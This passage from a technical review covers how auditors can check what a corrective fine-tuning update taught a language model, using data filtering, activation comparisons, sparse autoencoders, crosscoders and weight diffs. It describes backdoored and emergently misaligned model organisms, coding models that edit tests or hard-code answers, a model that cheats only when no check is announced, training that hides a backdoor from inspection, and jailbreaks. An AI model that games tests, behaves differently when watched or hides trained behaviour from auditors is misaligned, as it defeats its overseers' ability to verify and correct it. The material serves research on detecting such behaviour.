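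This was generally no better than removing examples at random, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases any less. The exception for refusal fits the OLMo 2 result, which also concerned whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned most of these habits, and that fine-tuning mainly led it to act as an assistant more consistently. Training on coding problems alone brought out all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier copy of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text.

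Bhalla and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a crude kind of fan fiction. They removed the relevant preference pairs, but preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of OLMo's training. So if filtering has no effect, an auditor can't conclude that the removed examples were harmless, because other examples or earlier training may be enough to produce the same behaviour.

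### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four small open models admit that a question cannot be answered. They selected 2.5% of each model's fine-tuning data from either end of an influence ranking, then tried deleting these examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses while keeping the prompts. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

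Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses had strong effects, and models admitted ignorance more often when the new responses did so and less often when the new responses attempted an answer.

The team then repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B's refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores on two safety tests, where higher is safer. The influential examples are those that the ranking predicted would strengthen refusal.

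| Change | WildJailbreak, influential examples | WildJailbreak, random examples | HarmBench, influential examples | HarmBench, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

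Rewriting influential examples to comply worsened HarmBench results far more than rewriting random ones, but on WildJailbreak the difference was negligible. Rewriting influential examples to refuse hurt performance on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when reweighting fails. This is useful for repairing a model, but it is weak evidence about what the original responses taught, because a rewritten response teaches something new and its effect depends partly on how much it differs from the original. When they instead chose examples whose activations most strongly represented unanswerable questions, rewriting the responses to admit ignorance had little effect, probably because many already did so.

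The failure of deletion here does not necessarily contradict the EleutherAI result, because Luo and colleagues deleted a fortieth of a varied dataset, while the EleutherAI team deleted a fifth of a dataset that was all bad advice.

### Editing one property at a time

Retraining without a group of examples can show that the group contributed to a behaviour, if removing random examples has less effect. It can't show which property of the examples mattered, because it removes all their properties at once. In the OLMo 2 case, at least two lessons fit the filtering result. The pairs may have taught the model to comply when a harmful request includes a formatting instruction. Or they may have weakened its refusals in general, and formatting instructions may already have made the model less likely to refuse.

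There is some evidence for the general explanation. Xiao and Aranguri added the probe vector to the activations of the model as it was before preference training. The model then complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but the vector had almost no effect on the same requests without one, so the model already responded differently to the two kinds of prompt. However, they built the vector from prompts with formatting instructions, so it may also carry some information about formatting.

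A more direct test would be to replace each formatting instruction in the top 30,000 pairs with a neutral sentence of similar length, leave both responses alone and retrain. Compliance on prompts with formatting instructions should fall if the model learned the condition from these pairs, and stay about the same if the pairs only weakened refusal. The same edit to random pairs would serve as a control.

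Edits of this kind have worked before, as when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of their safe and harmful answers. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training data, but the model used bold in as many answers as before. This model may have learned bold formatting earlier, so the failed edit doesn't show that models cannot learn it from examples. It is also uncertain whether the result would hold for other data.

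An edit can also change more than the researcher intends. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning one of five formatting habits, such as bold text, tables or emojis. Most of their methods reduced the other habits as well. Methods based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the target habit.

When cues always occur together, like the template and the announcement in the coding correction, changing only one can mislead the auditor. If the auditor replaces only the announcement, the retrained model may come to depend on the template instead. It would then still cheat on a casual request with no visible check, which could suggest that the announcement had never mattered. The auditor should retrain with the announcement changed, with the template varied, and with both, then test every version on prompts that contain each cue alone, both cues,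 and neither. This is practical with 400 examples, even with several random seeds, but the number of versions doubles with each additional cue.

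## What do changes in a model's activations reveal?

The auditor gives the earlier model and the corrected model the same text and compares their activations, the vectors they compute, at the same layer. Since the text is the same, any difference comes from the update. This comparison may point to something nobody had considered, whereas retraining on edited examples can show that a cue mattered only if the auditor thinks of the cue first.

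### One score for a whole layer

The simplest comparison reduces each layer to a single number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. It measures whether two models treat the same pairs of texts as similar. Let X hold the earlier model's activations, with one row per text, and let Y hold the corrected model's. After subtracting the mean of each column, the linear version of the score is

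CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the pattern of similarities between texts is the same in both models.

Suppose a layer of the coding model computes only two numbers for each prompt. The first is 1 for the correction's template and −1 for a casual message. The second is 1 if the prompt announces a check and −1 if it doesn't. The auditor uses four prompts, one for each combination. If the update doubles either number and leaves the other unchanged, CKA is 80/(√32 × √272), or about 0.86. Doubling the first might correspond to the lesson about format and doubling the second to the lesson about visible checks, but the auditor can't distinguish the two changes from the score.

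CKA also misses some changes completely. It stays at 1 if the update doubles all the activations, rotates them all together, or adds the same vector to every text's activations. With few texts and many dimensions, it is also biased toward making unrelated activations look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

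The CKA score is more useful for locating change. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) applied it to models fine-tuned for translation and found that their early layers had hardly changed. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) also found that representations changed most in the last layers, using four models trained on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then estimated which components drove performance on each task by removing the relevant information from the input and tracing the effect on the output. The layers with the most important components were often not the ones that had changed most. An auditor who examines only the layers with the lowest CKA may therefore miss the components responsible for what the model learned.

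### Reading the average difference as words

CKA discards any shift in activations that is the same for every text, but that shift can be informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method for interpreting it. The method uses the average difference as a whole, whereas sparse autoencoders and crosscoders (similar networks trained on two models at once) are meant to split such differences into separate features.

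The method starts with 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining dataset, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning. Both models read the first five tokens of each text. At the middle layer, the auditor subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then averages over the texts separately for each position:

δⱼ = average of [h′ⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x)]

Here h and h′ are the original and fine-tuned models' activations at token j of text x. Differences that depend on a particular text tend to average out. The result is five vectors, one per position, and the lens provides three ways to interpret them.

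The logit lens treats a vector as if it had come from the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get logits, and the auditor reads the tokens with the highest logits. However, a middle layer may represent a concept along a different direction from the last layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the layers in between can rotate and mix the information before it reaches the output, so the tokens may be misleading.

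Patchscope uses the model itself to express δⱼ in words. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats several words in the pattern "word → word" and ends with a placeholder, then replaces the activation at the placeholder with a scaled copy of δⱼ. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the vector represents. Minder and colleagues used another language model to choose the scale, and combined the results of several prompts. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens in their tests.

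In the last method, steering, the auditor adds a multiple of δⱼ at every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions, using the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the team asked the steered version of this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk for higher returns.

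### A test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training.

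The team then gave an auditing agent based on GPT-5 the token lists and the answers to 20 prompts with and without steering, and asked it what each model had been trained to do. For comparison, a chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same prompts. Some agents could also send a limited number of new prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 2 meant the agent had identified the topic, and higher grades required specific facts. For the misaligned models, identifying either the topic or the bad advice was enough for a 2.

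| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no new prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, up to 5 new prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 new prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, even compared with an agent that had ten times as many prompts. The best agent usually found the general subject of the training, but much less often described in detail what the model had learned.

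In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran the test on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. An agent with the lens results and no new prompts averaged a grade of 3.55, compared with 1.80 for a chat-only agent that used five prompts. The lens did best on risky financial advice, at 4.20, and worst on bad medical advice, at 2.93.

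### Why the trace is there

A model trained on cake recipes can show signs of that training after reading only five tokens of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspected that overfitting was the cause. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by always predicting text about baking, even before the input mentions it.

They tested this by removing the constant shift. As the fine-tuned model processed a text, they replaced the part of its activation along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three small models they tried, so the shift had been helping the models predict that data. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in two of the models, which suggests that the shift had made their predictions worse there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss rose slightly, but about as much as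 when they made the same replacement along directions taken from differences between random activations.

If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should also weaken it. The team added web text to 40,000 documents about false facts. One web text for every ten documents substantially weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, but the drop was much smaller in the other two models, so a trace can become hard to read even when the model has still learned the false facts.

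This matters for real corrections because developers may mix corrective examples with other data, as OpenAI did with its conversations about beneficial traits. Minder and colleagues also looked at ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found little or no trace of it. A blank result from the lens is therefore weak evidence that an update taught nothing unwanted.

The readability of activation differences also depends on how the model learned the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), it varied greatly with the training method, even among models that showed the behaviour about equally often. But more natural training does not always make a model harder to read. In two case studies in *How to train your model organism* (2026), the logit lens exposed the planted behaviour more clearly in models with better general abilities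 and more natural outputs.

### The topic without the rule

If an auditor applied the lens to the coding correction, it might return words such as "test", "bug" and "failing". These words would describe the training data accurately, but they would fit all five possible lessons.

The lens makes it especially hard to see lessons that apply only under certain conditions. For example, a model that has learned not to cheat when checks are visible can apply that lesson only after its input mentions a check. Five tokens of a web page will almost never mention one, so the average misses whatever the corrected model computes in response to an announced check.

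Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that training can hide a behaviour from the activation lens. They built models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. In one version of each model, they penalised the words associated with the behaviour whenever the trigger was absent. For most of the backdoors, the lens then ranked those words far lower, although the trigger still produced the behaviour.

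The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. One backdoored model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present, while its control always refused. When the team read the changes in the two models' weights as tokens, words about refusal ranked high for both. These words showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. An auditor could make a similar control for the coding correction by training a copy of the earlier model on the same 400 prompts with its original responses. Words that the lens returns only for the correction are more likely to reflect its effect than words returned for both updates, which probably reflect the subject of the prompts.

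To look for a conditional lesson, the auditor could also replace the web pages with matched prompts, with and without an announced check, and subtract twice:

[h′(check) − h(check)] − [h′(no check) − h(no check)]

Here h belongs to the earlier model and h′ to the corrected one. The general shift towards bugs and tests and the earlier model's own response to the announcement both cancel, leaving the part of the update's effect that depends on the check. Minder and colleagues did not test this version. It also loses one of the lens's main advantages, because the auditor must already suspect the cue.

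### How much did the update affect this response?

An update can have a strong effect on some texts and almost none on others, but an average over thousands of texts hides this difference. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), short for "tuning contribution", measures the effect on one prompt at a time.

Each layer of a language model adds a vector to the running activation. TuCo follows the fine-tuned model through a prompt and, at every layer, also gives the current activation to the same layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component. The fine-tuned layer's output minus this is the fine-tuning component. The method adds up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt, giving totals P and F, and then calculates

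TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If P has size 3 and F has size 1, TuCo is 0.25.

Comparing the two models' final activations is simpler, but it can miss changes that fine-tuning makes at earlier layers. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of example refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the final activations at first shrank, while TuCo grew. TuCo can also miss changes, because a vector that fine-tuning adds at one layer and subtracts at another cancels out in F.

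To check that the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, the team multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25. Raising it by 25% made Llama 2 13B agree 24% more often with statements of Christian belief. TuCo was also lower on web text than on chat prompts, as expected after chat training, and it separated the two well in eight of nine models.

Several known jailbreaks lowered TuCo, and in most of the models tested, TuCo was lower when a jailbreak succeeded than when it failed. In those cases, the models seem to have relied less on what fine-tuning had added.

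For a corrective update, the auditor could use the earlier model in place of the pretrained one. If the update contributed much less to casual tasks than to tasks in the correction's template, that would suggest the model had learned a narrow lesson. But the update may also respond to the template in ways unrelated to cheating, and Li, Sen and colleagues found that the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. The auditor would still have to check whether the model cheats on the casual tasks. TuCo could help choose which tasks to try, but Nuti and colleagues studied updates much larger than one trained on a few hundred examples, and a small correction might produce differences too faint to use.

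### Which prompts bring the behaviour back?

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a more direct way to choose prompts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of bad advice, using a system prompt that described them as malicious, evil assistants. After training, the smaller models gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

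The team then tried 18 system prompts, including requests for risky advice, ordinary professional roles and instructions to be helpful. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activation at the last token before its answer and measured that activation's cosine similarity to the average activation at the same point in the training examples. As an alternative predictor, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how close each prompt was to the training prompt in wording and meaning.

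They repeated the experiment with models that had learned a harmless habit. The models answered in capital letters in a language other than English, and had learned to do so under a prompt saying that they always capitalise their responses. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how often each prompt brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

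| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The prompts for capital letters suggest why text similarity did so badly. "Do not write in uppercase" has the same subject as the training prompt but asks for the opposite. A request to write like a town crier has little in common with the training prompt but could easily lead to capitals.

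The comparison somewhat favours activations, because the team chose the layer with the highest correlation. Activations may also have an advantage because, just before the model answers, they already contain information about what it is about to write, especially in the late layers that worked best for capital letters. The measure may therefore partly detect the coming behaviour rather than the trigger. The results are correlations, and the team did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour followed.

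An auditor may not need to know why the measure works to use it for choosing probes. Estimating the misalignment rate for one system prompt took 400 sampled answers, while measuring its similarity requires none. An auditor could therefore rank thousands of prompts by similarity and sample answers only for those at the top. In the coding case, the reference should be the activations from tasks on which the earlier model cheated, since the auditor is looking for prompts that bring the cheating back. The study tested inoculation prompting rather than later corrections, so the auditor should also sample answers for some low-ranked prompts to check that the ranking works.

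## Can changes be broken down into nameable features?

Comparing whole activations can help an auditor choose prompts, but it doesn't show which concepts the model was using. Sparse autoencoders, which Bhalla and colleagues used to examine preference data, can help identify those concepts by letting an auditor look for named features that an update strengthened or weakened.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

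An activation has a few thousand numbers, but a language model can represent far more concepts than that. Many researchers think that each concept has its own direction in activation space and that these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a strength fᵢ for each feature, which is either zero or positive. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b:

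x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training on a large number of activations minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term penalises differences between the activation and its copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them have a strength of zero on any given token. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate. Some newer autoencoders drop the second term and simply keep the k strongest features.

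This training uses no labels, so researchers name a feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest and describing what those texts share, often with help from a language model.

### Four ways to compare two models

The simplest comparison applies one dictionary to both models. The auditor trains it on the earlier model, runs both models on the same texts, and finds the difference in each feature's average strength between them. This works if both models represent a concept in about the same direction, which is plausible after a short update. But the dictionary may have no feature for a concept that the model learned during the update.

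An auditor can instead fine-tune the dictionary along with the model and look for features whose directions changed. Fine-tuning another copy of the dictionary on the old model's activations for the new data helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the changed weights. Researchers have used this approach to isolate features linked to the planted backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models at once. Each feature has a single strength fᵢ but two directions, dᵢ for the earlier model and dᵢ′ for the corrected one. If a feature represents a concept that only the corrected model has, dᵢ should shrink to zero, because it doesn't help reconstruct the earlier model's activations. The lengths of the two directions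 should therefore show whether a feature is shared or specific to one model.

The last option is to train an autoencoder on the activation difference, h′(x) − h(x), so that its whole dictionary of features describes what changed. In early tests on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a difference dictionary captured more of the change in the model's predictions than a crosscoder did.

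### Why crosscoders mislabel shared features

The original crosscoder penalises the lengths of both directions:

λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can make a shared concept look as if it belongs to one model. Suppose that whenever a concept appears, it has a size of 0.4 in the earlier model's activations and 3 in the corrected model's, and that λ is 1. If the crosscoder gives the concept a size of u in the earlier model, the cost is

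(0.4 − u)² + u

This is lowest at u = 0. The same calculation for the corrected model gives a size of 2.5. The concept therefore looks new in the crosscoder, although the update only strengthened it. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the correction created a habit the model already had.

A second error can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. If it has a size of 3 in each, one shared feature incurs a penalty of 6, and so do two separate features, one for each model (3 + 3). Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder may represent one unchanged concept as two differences.

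Minder and colleagues found both errors when they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to belong only to the chat model. The team measured how much of the base model's activations each feature's chat direction could explain, both in the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct and in the part other features had reconstructed. Most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model.

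They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no length penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. Small directions no longer shrink to zero, and splitting a concept into two features takes two of a limited number of places. Most of the features that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model passed the same check, including features for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

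### Reserving space for differences

BatchTopK still favours shared features, because one shared feature can improve the reconstruction of both models' activations. A small corrective update may change activations so little that the dictionary ends up with no features for it. Two methods from 2026 reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into shared features and features exclusive to each model. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder minimises

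‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + ‖h′ − Σ fᵢdᵢ′‖²

where the first sum covers the shared features and those exclusive to the first model, and the second covers the shared features and those exclusive to the second. An exclusive feature can't contribute to the other model's copy, so there is no pressure for it to become shared.

The first test used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The method found more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it also generally produced more false positives. The second test compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, with 5% of the dictionary reserved for features exclusive to one model. One Qwen feature controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority.

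The features found varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or numbers of exclusive features, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times. Some narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive features did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of unique features.

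A more serious problem for auditing a correction is that "mirror features" appeared in preliminary tests of the method on base models and their fine-tuned versions. These are features exclusive to one model that resemble features exclusive to the other. An audit would compare the same kind of pair, the earlier model and its corrected version.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed their method for such pairs. They label 20% of the dictionary as shared and add a term to the loss that measures how well the other 80% predicts the change in activations:

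‖(h′ − h) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum leaves out the shared features, so those features can't absorb the effects of fine-tuning. To get more text that shows these effects, the team also had the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all of the answers.

The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms like those used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six broadly misaligned, two with false beliefs, one with a secret word and one that preferred cats. For each model, they took the three features whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They counted a success if steering with one of these features changed the model's behaviour and the texts where that feature was strongest fit the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared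 features succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, though the paper is inconsistent and one version may have succeeded on five.

In the clearest case, the researchers had trained a model on false advice about baking cakes. Steering this model with one feature made it bring up oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. Steering the original model with the same feature made it agree that bakers recommend 450°F, which it had correctly denied without steering.

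Other successes were less clear. For the cat model, steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and in the original model it produced enthusiasm for animals in general. For models trained on bad medical advice, steering often led to risky financial suggestions or other harmful advice instead of medical advice. The feature controlled harmfulness, but an auditor reading the steered answers would probably misidentify what the model had been trained on.

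Kassem and colleagues also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model to see whether it would report differences that weren't there. Each feature's directions had almost the same length in both copies. This is reassuring, but an auditor also needs to know what the method returns after harmless fine-tuning, which changes activations too. The team compared Delta-Crosscoder only with other methods that look inside models, not with a language model that reads both models' answers.

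### How OpenAI found a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied one dictionary to both models. They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight subjects, such as health, law or car maintenance, and these copies became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

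The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned copies on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average strength increased in the misaligned copies. Then they steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and tested the 40 that caused the most misalignment at a range of strengths. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

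The most effective was feature 10, numbered by its place in the original ranking. In the pretraining data, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without rules. In comparisons between one such jailbreak and one harmless prompt, it activated more strongly on the jailbreak 96% of the time. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

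Adding feature 10's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a cartoon villain. When asked for one wish, it answered that it would wish for control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned copies reduced their misaligned answers. The change in the feature's average strength also perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the well-behaved ones.

Steering also helps explain why training strengthened the persona feature. When the team steered GPT-4o with it, without further training, the loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the feature was therefore one way for the model to fit bad advice in any subject.

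Feature 10 sometimes revealed a problem before the behavioural test did. It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Another GPT-4o model, trained on 6,000 coding examples that edited tests, skipped them or hard-coded the answers, also gave no misaligned answers to those questions. But it had a stronger feature 10 than a copy trained on honest code, and it was more deceptive in other tests.

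An auditor might have found feature 10 without knowing about the misalignment. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with examples from the training data instead of the 44 questions, feature 10 ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three of the sarcasm features were also in the top 75. Reading through the top 100 features would be practical, but the team still needed questions that elicited misaligned answers to show that any of them caused misalignment.

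A weak toxic persona feature (feature 10) doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Copies of GPT-4o trained on some human-written datasets gave misaligned answers even though the feature barely changed. Those copies were also often incoherent, so their misalignment may have had a different cause.

### Did re-training remove the persona?

Wang and colleagues then tried to correct the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, each for 35 steps of four examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. A small number of correct answers therefore repaired most of the model's behaviour, even when they were about health rather than code.

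The toxic persona feature weakened along with the behaviour, but after training on health advice it remained stronger than in the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. The team suggests that correct examples from the original subject may reverse the bad training, while examples from another subject mainly stop it from spreading.

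Averaging the feature's strength over general questions could still miss a persona that becomes active only when the prompt resembles code. Dubiński and colleagues later found this kind of conditional misalignment in corrected models. The activity that remained after health training could be a trace of such misalignment, or harmless.

An auditor could ask the original, misaligned and corrected models the same questions, with and without the system prompt that asks for a Python string, and measure feature 10. If the prompt strengthens the feature much more in the corrected model than in the original, the correction probably left the persona available in code-like contexts. The auditor could then subtract the feature's direction while using that prompt and check whether the misaligned answers stop.

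### Predicting side effects

Feature comparison might also reveal unintended changes. For example, training a model to forget hazardous biology could damage its knowledge of chemistry. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such effects without access to the fine-tuning data.

MNEME trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text or chat and identifies which features the update strengthened or weakened. A language model then describes each feature and assigns it to a subject. The researchers compared these subjects with the parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, where the updated model had become worse. For three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, the subjects matched with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses.

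The table gives the results for other kinds of update. As a second baseline, GPT-4o predicted the side effects from the training topic.

| Training and side effect | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, loss of academic ability | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Insecure code, harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of complete obedience, harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
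| Ordinary instruction data, harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The paper's introduction gives lower figures for two of these, 50% for harmful behaviour after insecure code and 85% for ordinary instruction data.

The three results for harmful behaviour are also weaker than they look. The reported scores are consistent with a test containing only positive cases, on which a method that flagged every feature would score 100%, so they don't show how often MNEME would raise a false alarm. For ordinary instruction data, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking at the model.

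Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did find that further training on texts where the affected features were strong could partly reverse the side effects, but such training could also change much else in the model.

### Change, cause and lesson

An auditor who reports that a correction "strengthened the honesty feature" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the feature changed, that it causes the new behaviour, or that its label describes what the model learned.

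To show that a feature changed, the auditor should run the models on the same texts and check that the difference isn't an artefact of the dictionary. A real change should reappear when the auditor retrains the dictionary with another random seed. It should also be larger than the change after harmless training on the same prompts. Including the original model would show whether the feature returned to its old strength or overshot it.

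To show that a feature causes the behaviour, the auditor has to intervene on it. Suppose a feature for deception weakened when the coding model stopped editing tests. The auditor could restore the feature to its earlier strength in the corrected model and see whether the model edits tests again. Weakening it in the earlier model should reduce test editing, but the model should still be able to edit ordinary files. Changing other features by the same amount should have less effect on test editing.

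Wang and colleagues could make even the original GPT-4o misbehave by strengthening the toxic persona feature, so success in this test would not prove that the correction had left a hidden habit behind. The auditor should therefore compare the corrected model with the original at the same steering strength. The feature may also be only one of several causes. Different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-4o, and no single feature matched the full pattern of misbehaviour in any misaligned copy.

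The claim about the label is the hardest to establish. A label summarises the texts where a feature is strong, and those texts may come from data unrelated to the correction. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues increased theirs to about 114,000 features, they found about six related features for harmful behaviour, compared with one or two in a smaller dictionary.

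Even an accurate label can leave out the rule the model learned. Suppose the coding correction strengthens a feature for honest admissions of failure, and weakening that feature brings the cheating back. The model could still have learned any of the five possible lessons. The auditor should measure the feature on matched tasks that vary the template and the announced check separately, and use the results to predict where the model will cheat. If the feature is strong only when a prompt announces a check, the model has probably learned to be honest where checks are visible, even though the feature's label mentions only honesty.

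## What do changes in weights and output probabilities reveal?

Comparisons of activations and features can miss a cue that never appears in the text an auditor runs through the models. Weights are the same for every prompt, so comparing them avoids this problem. Subtracting the earlier model's weights from the corrected model's gives a complete record of the update, but that record can contain billions of numbers.

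### Breaking an update into directions

Let W be a weight matrix in the earlier model and W′ the same matrix in the corrected model. The update changed it by ΔW = W′ − W. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this change as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix's input contains the direction v₁, the first part adds the direction u₁ to the output, multiplied by σ₁. The numbers σ are called singular values. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

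Suppose a matrix in the coding model has two inputs. The first is 1 if the prompt announces a check, and the second is 1 if the prompt uses the correction's template. The update changes the matrix by

ΔW = [3, −0.4; 4, 0.3]

with a semicolon between the rows. An announced check now adds (3, 4) to the output, which has length 5. The template adds (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. These two vectors are at right angles, so they are the two parts of the decomposition, with σ₁ = 5 and σ₂ = 0.5. If the auditor keeps only the first part, the change becomes [3, 0; 4, 0], which responds to the check and ignores the template.

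In a real model, nobody has labelled the inputs, so the auditor would see that one direction dominates but not that it concerns checks. As with activations, the largest change may not be the most important.

### Directions as traces of training

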